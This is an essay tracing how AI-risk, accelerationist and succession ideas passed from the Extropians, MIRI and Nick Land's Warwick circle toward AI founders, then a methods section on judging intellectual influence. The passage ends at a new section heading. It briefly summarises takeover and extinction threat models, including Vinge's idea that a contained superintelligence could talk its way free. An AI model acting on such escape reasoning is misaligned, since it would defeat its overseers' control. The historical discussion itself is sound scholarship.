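# How Accelerationist and Rationalist Ideas Reached the People Building AI

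## What are the ideas, and where did they start?

Several of the people who founded, funded or staffed today's leading artificial intelligence companies hold or quote ideas that small groups developed in the 1990s. One group argued on a mailing list run from California, and another gathered around a philosophy department in the English Midlands. Both expected machines to overtake human intelligence within decades, but people disagreed, both within and between the groups, about what to do. Three doctrines emerged from their arguments. AI risk is the claim that AI more capable than humans could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Accelerationism is a family of views that technology and capitalism should speed up rather than be restrained. Succession is the view that it would be acceptable, or good, for machines to replace humans as the leading intelligence.

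The argument for AI risk starts from a feedback loop. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than humans at intellectual work can design an even better one. The argument also holds that a machine's skill at reaching goals doesn't limit what those goals can be. Such a machine could therefore steer the world more effectively than humans can, towards goals that take no account of human interests unless somebody managed to include them. This could end badly even if nobody designed the machine to be malicious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit most closely identified with this view, now holds that "the default outcome is human extinction" and wants AI development to stop until someone solves the problem.

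Accelerationism's core ideas are less settled, because people who share little else have argued for faster change. The British philosopher Nick Land argued that markets fund technology, which speeds up markets in turn, and that this loop is already beyond anyone's control. He thought trying to slow it only protects institutions that it is already dissolving, and he did not promise that humans would benefit. More optimistic accelerationists expect people to benefit greatly. They argue for speed because new technology has historically done far more good than harm, and because delay causes deaths that nobody counts.

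Belief in succession rests on the claim that what matters in human beings is knowledge, culture and mind rather than their bodies. If that is true, and if machines will carry these further than biological humans can, then machines taking over looks more like inheritance than extinction. A believer in succession and a believer in AI risk can therefore agree completely about what will happen but disagree about whether what replaces humanity would contain anything of value.

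### Good, Vinge, Moravec

The feedback loop comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine set to designing better machines would cause an "explosion", ending in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. In his better-known 1965 paper, he argued for haste, writing, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." But he also wrote that the machine would be the last invention humans need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

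Quotations of the passage tend to omit the proviso. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) credits the 1965 paper with the first clear statement of the idea, but quotes the passage without it. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good himself suspected the word "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should have been "extinction".

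Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in history, but he meant technical progress in general. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought nobody could prevent it, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure someone else got there first. He also thought nobody could contain it, because a mind running a million times faster than the people confining it would, over what felt to it like years, come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He didn't think built-in rules would work either, since rules strict enough to be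 safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour machines with fewer restrictions. He listed human extinction as a possible result, though not the most frightening one. He recommended more work on amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces, because people might have more control over that route.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was cheerful about much the same prospect. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, first tries to estimate when it would arrive. Moravec calculated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's work, and 10,000 times that, or ten trillion, to match the whole brain. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach the human figure in a little over twenty years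 and a personal computer in forty. Software was harder to forecast, and there he relied on robots developing through the same stages as animals had.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that machines would succeed humans. Humans inherit culture as well as genes, he wrote, and culture evolves faster. Once machines can maintain and improve themselves, culture will no longer need human bodies to carry it, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He called the machines humanity's progeny and meant it warmly. He also proposed a way for individuals to join them, in which a robot surgeon would copy the brain into a computer layer by layer, discarding the tissue as it went. But this would not preserve individuals as we know them, because Moravec expected the copies to swap and merge memories until life, death and identity lost their present meaning.

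### The Extropians

These ideas met on the Extropians' mailing list, which never had more than a few hundred members. Max More, an English philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles, had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The magazine was one route for Moravec's ideas. The wiki Reboil lists a review of *Mind Children* in the second issue, by More under his earlier name of Max T. O'Connor, and two articles by Moravec across the magazine's seventeen issues. More used "extropy" to mean a measure of intelligence, vitality, opportunity and growth. *The Extropian Principles*, which he posted to the list in 1996, describes Extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase extropy. Most members of the list were strongly libertarian.

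*A double feature on the Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler as prominent members. *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, places the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil with Moravec and Minsky among the well-known names behind the movement, though this doesn't necessarily mean Kurzweil took part in the mailing list. Goertzel was uneasy about the group, and reproduced an exchange in which Moravec answered "But I would" when an interviewer refused to liken failed reptile lineages to people at the bottom of the economic ladder.

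Most people on the list wanted to hurry, but not everyone did. In December 1998 Bostrom, then a doctoral student in London, wrote that he saw no reason why a superintelligence would have to be moral, since it might recognise what was good and still not be motivated to do it. He argued that its builders should therefore give it strong moral drives, preferably ones that valued human survival. In a reply that the archive dates to the same day, Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He said that values written in by hand would go wrong, and that if "human" were defined too rigidly, the machine might keep you alive and screaming for ever. He thought it was better to build a mind that sought correct answers and let it work out morality for itself, and that making sure it was kind to humans would be immoral.

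### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky, who wrote that, is now the best-known advocate of stopping AI, so his change of view matters. He described it in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, which the site Read the Sequences has collected. He was writing from memory years later, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events. The 1998 message confirms his starting point independently of his later memory.

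He began as an enthusiast. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at the age of nine and coming away with a world divided between the engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had always tried to stop them. In November 1996, at 17, he wrote the first version of an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". By 1997 he had an argument for building superintelligence as fast as possible, which he sets out in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It has a mathematical look. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so the expected value of an action *a* is

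*p* × (value of *a* if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

According to this argument, if life has no meaning, no action is better than any other, so one should act as though it has meaning. Humans have failed for millennia to discover that meaning, but a superintelligence could discover it and, having understood what is right, would do it. If it wiped out humanity, then either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right, and in both cases there would be no grounds for objecting.

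The argument's weak point is its assumption that any mind that works out what is right must feel bound by it. The cancelling term is harmless in itself, but it gave him a reason not to look further. Around 1997 or 1998, a debate about molecular nanotechnology convinced him that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. This was his first real fright, but it didn't slow him down. He concluded that AI had to arrive before nanoweapons did.

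On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became MIRI in 2013. Brian Atkins provided the initial money. According to MIRI's own history, the original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky writes that he realized in 2000 that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Atkins, who was funding him, was presumably one of them, so Yudkowsky began designing a fallback morality for that case. He did it almost as a courtesy, but it made him work out in technical detail, for the first time, how to put a morality into a machine.

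For a while this changed little. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky began "Friendly AI" as a contingency plan and still meant to start coding as soon as the money came in. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out a design for a benevolent machine. Having a fallback made it easier for him to admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and then a 20 per cent chance.

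In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky writes that he finally gave up the old view because of a science fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thinking. Comparing this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, he saw that all three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. In a machine, the process has two parts. A model predicts which outcomes each action would bring about, and a utility function scores those outcomes. More intelligence improves the predictions and the search for good actions, but it does not change the scores, which can be anything. Looking back at his 1997 design, he decided that it would have converted everything in reach, including humanity, into generic tools, "computers without programs to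 run, stored energy without a use".

Bostrom had put much of this to Yudkowsky in 1998, and another of the essays mentions an unnamed person who had asked even earlier how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. Yet the essays that trace the change credit Atkins, a remark by a reader named Emil Gilliam, and the story, not Bostrom. Much of the 1998 message survived the change. Yudkowsky still believed that hand-written values would probably go wrong. He only stopped believing that a machine left to itself would find the right ones, and without that belief the rest of his position became alarming.

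The reversal took place over roughly 2000 to 2003, according to both Yudkowsky and MIRI. The doubt dates from the institute's first year, but retellings sometimes place the whole reversal in that year.

### Warwick

Nick Land, who began teaching philosophy at the University of Warwick in 1987, reached a similar forecast starting from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). In that book, the French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push its dissolving tendencies further. Land chose the second option but abandoned the hope that it would bring liberation. In his essay "Circuitries" (1992), a year before Vinge's paper, he predicted that artificial intelligence would surpass biological intelligence in perhaps a few decades.

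"Meltdown", a talk Land gave at Warwick's Virtual Futures conference in 1994, tells the history of capitalism as the story of a planet "captured by a technocapital singularity". In his account, trade and machinery drive each other in a runaway loop, and states, families and the human sense of self act as a security system that fails to contain it. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," Land said. He wrote in the manner of William Gibson's cyberpunk novels, with few explicit premises or conclusions and nothing like Moravec's arithmetic. Yudkowsky came to fear a machine with the wrong goals, which leaves open the possibility of a machine with the right ones. Land, by contrast, saw the intelligence as the whole circuit of markets and machines, which has no place where anyone could set a goal.

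The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit formed at Warwick in 1995 around Land and the cultural theorist Sadie Plant. Its members, including the critic Mark Fisher and the musician Steve Goodman, mixed philosophy with jungle music, horror fiction and invented occult systems. The music journalist Simon Reynolds, who profiled the group at the end of the decade, found that the university was unwilling to admit the group had ever officially existed. Plant left in 1997 and Land in 1998. Robin Mackay, a former student who later co-edited Land's writings, wrote in a 2012 memoir that Land did go mad, in any ordinary sense of the word. Land afterwards moved to Shanghai, where he worked as a journalist and editor.

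The name "accelerationism" came later, from the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys. He used it on his blog in 2008 and then in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) for the idea that the way beyond capitalism is through more capitalism. He mainly had French theory of the 1970s in mind, counted Land among its heirs, and thought the whole line of thought was a mistake.

### Three movements that carried the ideas on

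LessWrong is the forum where Yudkowsky's followers became a community. Hanson had started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky published several hundred essays there on reasoning, morality and AI, known as the Sequences. He used them to seed LessWrong in February 2009. Its members call themselves rationalists, and much of what they discuss has nothing to do with AI, but recruitment was part of the plan. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that in 2003 Yudkowsky already hoped to write a book on rationality to attract brilliant programmers, and that by 2009 the institute was calling LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment".

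Effective altruism began separately, in charity evaluation in the United States and moral philosophy at Oxford, and took its name in 2011. Its followers try to do the most good per unit of money or work, which at first usually meant paying for malaria nets. Many of them came to AI through the argument that if a catastrophe would cut off all future generations, even a small reduction in its probability could outweigh a great deal of present relief. Accepting the argument did not mean endorsing Yudkowsky's institute. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors.

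Neoreaction is an anti-democratic blog movement that the programmer Curtis Yarvin began in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. He argued that democracies govern badly and that a state should be run like a company, under a chief executive with full authority. The movement's other name, the Dark Enlightenment, comes from a 2012 essay by Land. Yarvin wrote little about AI in his early posts, but the movement belongs in this history because he argued with rationalists and because Land, who came from accelerationism, took up his ideas.

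In 2010 neoreaction did not yet connect the British line to the Californian one, because Land's essay was still two years away. Only Yarvin's side of the connection was in place. In January of that year he debated Hanson in California on whether betting markets should guide government. Ideas could certainly have crossed earlier. More was English, Bostrom was in London, and *The Tomorrow People*, an *Observer* cover story (McClellan, 1995), had introduced British readers to the Extropians in the year the Warwick unit formed. It is unclear whether anyone at Warwick noticed. Timelines has no entry for Land or the unit, but this is weak evidence against contact because it covers only one American institute. People on the Californian side had many contacts with one another, and some disagreed openly. Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, both commented on *The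 Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), and Legg objected that whoever insists on solving safety first will probably not finish first.

| Date | People | Contact | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1996 | More, Moravec | More's magazine reviews *Mind Children* and prints two articles by Moravec (Reboil) | Californian |
| 1995–1997 | Land, Plant, Fisher, Goodman | Colleagues and students in the Warwick unit | British |
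| March 1995 | Extropians, British press | *Observer* cover story (McClellan); no sign that Warwick responded | Possible crossing |
| December 1998 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Dispute on the Extropians' list over whether superintelligence implies morality (Yudkowsky) | Californian |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins | Found the Singularity Institute (Timelines) | Californian |
| February 2006 | Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel | Thiel joins the institute's board of advisers (Timelines) | Californian |
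| 2006–2008 | Hanson, Yudkowsky | Write on the same blog, then debate there how suddenly AI would take off (Timelines) | Californian |
| 2007–2010 | Goertzel, Yudkowsky | Goertzel is the institute's director of research (Timelines) | Californian |
| September 2008 | Legg, Yudkowsky | Argue in blog comments about building AI before solving safety (Yudkowsky) | Californian |
| January 2010 | Yarvin, Hanson | Public debate on government by betting market | Californian and neoreactionary |
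| To 2010 | Land, Yudkowsky's circle | No contact recorded in the institute's chronology (Timelines) | None known |

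## How can influence be told from coincidence?

Nick Land in 1992 and Vernor Vinge in 1993 made much the same forecast about superhuman machines, and there is no known link between the two texts. They may have reached it independently, they may both have drawn it from the computing and science fiction of the 1980s, or the idea may have passed between their circles without leaving a trace. We can't tell which from the similarity alone.

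This question comes up constantly in claims about where AI founders got their ideas. Influence here means that a person holds, phrases or acts on an idea partly because it reached them from a particular source. Resemblance means that two people hold similar ideas and there is no evidence yet that one took them from the other. If both drew on an earlier text, person or setting, their ideas have a common source, and neither person's ideas explain the other's.

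### Skinner's conditions

The strictest rules come from Quentin Skinner, a Cambridge historian of political thought. His 1969 essay "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" lists what a historian would have to show before saying that an earlier writer, A, influenced a later one, B. *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées* (Carvalho, 2023) summarizes the conditions. B must have studied A's works, and their doctrines must be genuinely similar. B could not have found the doctrine in any writer other than A. The similarity must also be very unlikely to be random, which means ruling out that B thought of the doctrine independently.

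Historians commonly say that Thomas Hobbes influenced John Locke. Skinner thought this claim failed because historians could show neither that Locke knew Hobbes's work nor that he had no other source for the ideas. Carvalho points out that Skinner gave no example of a claim that passed these tests. Skinner also wasn't sure that anyone could ever rule out independent invention.

Skinner's reasons go back to an earlier essay, *The Limits of Historical Explanations* (1966), in which he imagined a historian trying to prove to a stubborn sceptic that Hobbes influenced Locke. The historian shows that Locke owned Hobbes's books, then that he talked about them, then that their arguments run parallel. At each stage the sceptic can put the match down to chance, because nobody can find out what Locke would have written without Hobbes. The sceptic would have to give in if every one of Locke's ideas turned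 up in Hobbes in identical language. But that would prove copying, and historians use the word "influence" for something more partial.

Asking the thinkers themselves doesn't solve the problem. Someone who names a source may want to borrow a fashionable authority's prestige or hide a duller or more compromising source, or may have picked up the ideas second-hand. Skinner saw "no procedure available for converting testimony about intellectual relationships into evidence" of those relationships. Interviewers often ask AI executives which books shaped them, and the executives have an incentive to give an impressive answer.

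Making the claim vaguer does not help either. If Locke only absorbed Hobbesian ideas that were in general circulation, he could have got them from many other writers. Skinner argued that a claim this loose is really just a report that one writer reminds the observer of another.

In *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, Hyrkkänen (1983) tested the conditions on a case that looks easy. Eduard Bernstein was a German Marxist editor who moved to London in 1888, after the Swiss government expelled his newspaper's staff. He soon began attending lectures at the Fabian Society, whose members expected socialism to come through elections and reform. By the end of the 1890s he had adopted much the same view. Friedrich Engels had worried about his ties to the Fabians, the Fabians were proud of their part in his conversion, and Rosa Luxemburg deplored it. Later historians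 mostly agreed that the Fabians had changed his mind.

Yet reformist socialists were common across the industrial world by then, so Bernstein could have found the idea elsewhere. One of the historians who argued for Fabian influence conceded that Bernstein might have become a reformist without ever meeting a Fabian. Hyrkkänen thinks it more useful to suppose that Bernstein and the Fabians faced the same problems and gave similar answers. Bernstein himself repeatedly denied the influence, but one historian found the denials too eager and too frequent to be convincing. If a denial counts as evidence of influence just as an admission would, Bernstein's testimony cannot help settle the question.

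Hyrkkänen concludes that influence is "practically impossible to prove". He adds that even a proven influence would not explain why Bernstein took up these ideas and not the others around him.

### Why historians kept the word

Most historians still talk about influence, with some reason. The medievalist Francis Oakley objected that Skinner's tests were paralysing. Much of Oakley's work traces the later effects of conciliar theory, the doctrine that a general council of the Church could overrule a pope. Fasolt, in *Voluntarism and Conciliarism in the Work of Francis Oakley*, accepts that the theory had a lasting influence on early modern political thought and gives Oakley much of the credit for tracing it. Skinner later told interviewers that he had written his early attacks in a frustrated rage, and he called them philosophically ill-judged.

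The condition about other sources is too strict. *Unit-Ideas Unleashed* (Knight, 2012) points out that calling something a cause doesn't mean it was the only cause, or even that the outcome depended on it, since something else could have played the same part. A founder can learn an idea from a blog even if ten books also contain it. The books make it harder to be confident that the blog was the source, but they don't make the blog irrelevant.

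Carvalho would keep the concept of influence for cases where a historian can trace the passage from source to recipient. Carvalho's example is the *Instruction* that Catherine II of Russia issued in 1767 to the commission that was to draft a new legal code. At least 245 of its 526 articles come from Montesquieu. Catherine had been reading *The Spirit of the Laws* since 1754 and went back to it in 1765, when she wrote to the philosopher d'Alembert that she had pillaged Montesquieu without naming him. The historian therefore has matching text, dates in the right order and a confession from the time. Skinner could reply that this too is copying. But Catherine was reading the book to reform Russia, and Montesquieu had not written it for that, so even someone who borrows wholesale can do something new with the material.

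Carvalho also gives a cautionary example. Around 1900 the German jurist Georg Jellinek argued that the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 came mainly from the bills of rights of the American states. Émile Boutmy, a French political scientist, replied that it owed as much to Rousseau and the French Enlightenment. Both men compared passages and found parallels. Each reached a conclusion that suited his national pride, since Jellinek traced the American ideas back to the Protestant Reformation, which began in Germany, though he denied any such motive. Historians now see the Declaration as the product of many compromises. Writers on Silicon Valley face a similar temptation, because they can embarrass a founder with a link to Land or flatter one with a link to an Oxford philosopher.

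### Rivals, colleagues and simultaneous discovery

Historians of ideas mostly compare texts, while sociologists ask who met whom, who paid, and what people stood to gain by agreeing. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), Randall Collins mapped networks of philosophers over more than two thousand years in Asia and Europe. He found that the eminent ones clustered in chains of teachers and pupils and in circles of rivals who knew one another. He argued that because attention is scarce, a field has room for only about three to six schools at once, and ambitious people win a place by contradicting somebody. Ideas therefore spread through disputes as well as friendships. Yudkowsky's 1998 message telling Bostrom that he had it exactly wrong is this kind of contact, and a search for admirers alone would miss it.

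In their survey "The New Sociology of Ideas" (2001), Charles Camic and Neil Gross urged researchers to look at local settings, such as a department or a circle of colleagues, before appealing to the spirit of an age. Camic had earlier (1992) examined why the sociologist Talcott Parsons built his theory on European predecessors and passed over the American institutional economists, whose work he knew well. He traced the choice to the institutionalists' poor reputation among Parsons's colleagues at Harvard. The influences a thinker acknowledges may therefore depend more on colleagues' opinions than on what the thinker has read. This suggests one way that testimony about influence can mislead, as Skinner worried.

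In "A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements" (2005), Scott Frickel and Neil Gross treated new schools of thought as something like political movements, with members who push a programme of ideas against resistance from others in the field. They expected such a movement to start when high-status people have complaints about the prevailing view. They expected it to grow if it can get jobs, money and prestige, if recruits have places to meet, and if members put their case in terms outsiders already care about. If this is right, LessWrong may have helped spread the idea of AI risk as much by bringing recruits together as by publishing the argument for it.

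Robert K. Merton made the case for coincidence in a 1961 paper on "singletons and multiples." He argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, because once the necessary knowledge is available, more than one person will put it together. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had three or more. Knight reports that Maurice Mandelbaum made a similar point about philosophy. Mandelbaum thought that ideas could recur without anyone passing them on, much as archaeologists sometimes find that a people invented a technology for itself.

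The idea of machines that design better machines could easily have occurred to several people independently. Anyone who sees engineering as a job, and thinks machines can do jobs, is close to having it. The easier an idea is to reach, the weaker the evidence of influence when two people share it. Odd details that they share, such as an unusual word or a copied mistake, are better evidence.

### Friends who already agreed

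Contact between people can also be misleading evidence of influence. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Organisations may also recruit or fund people who already share their views, which is called selection. In both cases, the members of a group can share a belief that none of them got from the others.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the question parents ask, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. But they might have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because both like danger and met through a love of roller coasters. Or both might be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 and jump because it is collapsing. Restraining Joey would test for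 influence, since it would make Ian less likely to jump only if Joey's example was affecting him, but historians can rarely run such a test.

The causal diagram has an arrow for each direct effect. Joey and Ian each have some level of a hidden trait, say thrill-seeking. An arrow runs from each man's trait to his own behaviour. Arrows also run from both traits to the friendship, because similar people befriend each other. The arrow in dispute goes from Joey's earlier behaviour to Ian's later behaviour.

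Joey's jump would predict Ian's even if it had no influence on him. Joey's jump is a clue to Joey's hidden trait, which is a clue to Ian's because the two are friends. Ian's trait is a clue to whether Ian will jump. Studying only pairs of friends doesn't remove the problem, because friendship is what links the two traits.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Take 200 people, half of whom have a taste for speculation about the future. Each person has one friend, always from the same half. Whatever their friends think, 80 per cent of those with the taste come to worry about AI, as do 10 per cent of those without it. A researcher who can't see who has the taste finds that 72 per cent of worried people's friends also worry, compared with 23 per cent of unworried people's friends. Nobody in the example has persuaded anybody, but the worry seems to be spreading from friend to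 friend.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that if a hidden trait affects both whom people form ties with and how they behave, observational data cannot separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, without strong extra assumptions. One-way ties don't reliably reveal influence either. Some researchers had hoped that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, a stronger correlation in one direction would indicate influence. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found unequal correlations, because the people whom others named differed systematically in the hidden trait. A founder who reads a blogger who has never heard of him has this kind of one-way tie.

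When people imitate their friends, a trait that has no effect can also look like a cause. If fear of AI happened to start among programmers and spread through their friendships, programmers would be more likely to fear AI even if programming did nothing to cause it.

Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan (2009) measured how much homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, could be mistaken for influence in one real network. They followed 27.4 million users of an instant messaging service and recorded each day who adopted a new mobile application. Using 46 personal and network characteristics, they matched users who had an adopter among their contacts with users who were about as likely to have one but did not, then compared the two groups' adoption rates. Methods that ignored homophily overstated peer influence by 300 to 700 per cent, and homophily explained more than half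 of the apparent contagion.

Even the corrected estimate may be too high because, as Shalizi and Thomas note, matching only accounts for recorded traits. The percentages describe one product on one network, so they are no basis for discounting claims about philosophy. But the error probably runs in the same direction for beliefs about AI, since researchers and founders choose their colleagues with some care.

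One remedy is to find evidence of the hidden trait, which in a history of ideas means a dated record of what someone believed before the contact. Another is to compare with someone who is just as similar but couldn't have had any influence. In 2008, Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis used this method to study the finding that widowed men die sooner. They compared the death of a man's wife with the death of his ex-wife, whom he had also chosen to marry, and found that only the wife's death raised his own risk of dying. The rough equivalent here is to check whether founders who had never met a rationalist held the same fears at the same time.

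### From guesses to odds

Skinner concluded that anyone who traces influences is stuck with "the language of betting and guessing". He meant it as a criticism, but some bets are better than others, and political scientists who study single cases have worked out rules for placing them. They call the method process tracing. For each piece of evidence, the researcher asks how likely it would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio, and Bayes's rule combines the ratios:

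posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

The prior odds are how likely the claim looked before anyone considered the evidence. A ratio above 1 raises them, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the evidence looks.

Stephen Van Evera (1997) distinguished four kinds of test. A straw in the wind slightly raises or lowers the odds that a claim is true. A true claim has to pass a hoop test, so failing one nearly rules the claim out, but many false claims pass too. Finding a smoking gun nearly confirms a claim, but most true claims never produce one, so its absence means little. A doubly decisive test gives strong evidence whether a claim passes or fails, but historians seldom get one. The numbers below are invented to show how these tests can be expressed as ratios.

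| Test | Example for the claim that B got an idea from A | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Ratio if passed | Ratio if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | B uses a similar image | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hoop | B had access to A's work beforehand | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | B's private notes from the time credit A | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.7 |
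| Doubly decisive | A complete run of B's dated drafts contains A's passage at the point where the idea enters | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

By the same rule, a historian can't count both a denial and an admission by Bernstein as evidence that the Fabians influenced him. If a denial raises the odds of influence, an admission must lower them.

### Musk's boot loader

In early August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. About a day later he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is not needed after that.

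Musk used the image again in 2025, this time without the hope. *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI*, a column in The Irish Times, quotes the 2025 post and compares Musk's ideas with Land's. The columnist wouldn't bet on Musk having read Land, but takes the image as a sign of how far Land's ideas have "filtered through". This is close to the loose kind of claim that Skinner thought was about the observer. It also starts from the wrong post, because Musk was already using the image in August 2014 and any influence would have to predate that.

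Knight recommends breaking compound ideas into their smallest parts before comparing them, because two doctrines can look related and still differ in important ways. Musk and Land both think that machines may surpass humans and that the human role is to get them started. But Moravec thought so too, and Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that humans were creating their own successors. Land's distinctive idea is that markets and machines form a single runaway circuit, and Musk's post contains nothing like it. Musk also hoped that the view they shared was wrong, which was never Land's attitude.

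The resemblance is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2. This figure and the others in the example are illustrations, and readers can substitute their own. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4 that Land's work, directly or through other people, lay behind the remark. There is no recorded contact between Land and Musk before that date, but few people would have noted such a contact even if it had occurred, so the missing record gets a ratio of 0.5 rather than one close to zero. Musk was also recommending another book on the same subject at the time, which leaves less for Land's work to explain, so this gets another ratio of 0.5.

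1/4 × 1.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075

Odds of 0.075 to 1 are a probability of about 7 per cent. Someone who started from even odds would finish at 23 per cent.

The same calculation for Bostrom can start from the same prior odds of 1 to 4. *Superintelligence* could have prompted the phrase without containing it, and it does suggest a related idea, that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. The similarity can therefore be given a likelihood ratio of 1.2 again. A public recommendation of the book a day before the remark is perhaps eight times as likely if the book prompted the remark than if it didn't.

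1/4 × 1.2 × 8 = 2.4

That is a probability of about 71 per cent. Musk certainly had contact with the book, but the recommendation is the evidence of that contact, so multiplying the odds by another 3 would count one fact twice and raise the figure to 88 per cent. Ratios can be multiplied only if they are independent, meaning that once you have assumed the influence did or didn't happen, one piece of evidence gives no further clue to another. The calculation for Land also involves some double counting, though less. A man absorbed in Bostrom is less likely to leave traces of reading anyone else, so the two ratios of 0.5 overlap. With only one of them, Land's figure rises to 13 per cent.

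The results for Bostrom and Land needn't add up to 100, because both could have contributed, or neither. Musk had programmed since childhood and could have thought of the boot loader metaphor on his own. He had also expressed concern about AI in a television interview that June, so Bostrom's book probably didn't start the worry, even if it prompted the remark.

### Five kinds of influence and four grades

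The book may have sharpened a fear that Musk already had, and he may have found the words for it himself. Arguments about influence often go wrong by failing to distinguish between such effects. An idea, or the people who hold it, can have at least five, and each requires its own evidence.

The most familiar kind of influence is persuasion, in which someone comes to believe what they didn't believe before. Showing it requires a record of the earlier belief, which is why Yudkowsky's 1998 message is so useful. Another kind is supplying words to someone whose mind is already made up. Shared vocabulary is good evidence of this second kind but weak evidence of anything deeper, and the same limit applies to studies of how AI executives talk.

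A circle of believers can also give someone access, through an introduction, an invitation or a dinner with investors. Emails and guest lists can establish this. The person who benefits may not care about the idea. Believers can also select people by hiring and funding those who already agree, which gives staff and money to a belief that had neither, without changing anyone's mind. Brian Atkins did more than one of these things for Yudkowsky. He paid for the institute and, by Yudkowsky's account, helped start the rethinking that reversed its direction.

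Lastly, people can use an idea to justify a decision they already made for other reasons. Comparing dates is the best check. If someone made the decision before encountering the idea, the idea didn't cause it, although it may have made the decision easier to defend and harder to reverse.

From here on, each claim of influence gets one of four grades.

| Grade | What the evidence has to show | Example |
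|---|---|---|
| Documented | Contact came first, and there is a direct trace of the borrowing, such as copied wording, a record from the time, or an acknowledgement that other evidence supports | Moravec's ideas reached the Extropians, whose magazine reviewed his book and printed his articles |
| Probable | Contact and timing fit, and influence is likelier than the alternatives, but nobody has ruled those out | Bostrom's book prompted Musk's boot loader remark |
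| Resemblance only | The ideas are similar, but nothing favours borrowing over coincidence, selection or a common source | Land's work lay behind Musk's remark |
| Contradicted | Dates or records conflict with the claim | Land took his 1992 forecast from Vinge's 1993 paper |

Each grade applies to one claim about one idea and one kind of influence. Land can't have taken anything in 1992 from Vinge's 1993 paper, but Vinge had also written about the singularity in *Omni* in 1983, and a claim that Land drew on that article would be graded "resemblance only". Similarly, a person's influence through access can be documented while the evidence for their influence through persuasion is no more than a resemblance.

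Contact alone isn't enough to rate a claim of influence "probable". Yudkowsky replied to Bostrom's 1998 argument and within five years had accepted its main point, but his own account of the change doesn't credit Bostrom. The claim that Bostrom persuaded him therefore remains "resemblance only" unless a letter or draft is found that supports a higher rating.

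## Did rationalists help to create DeepMind?

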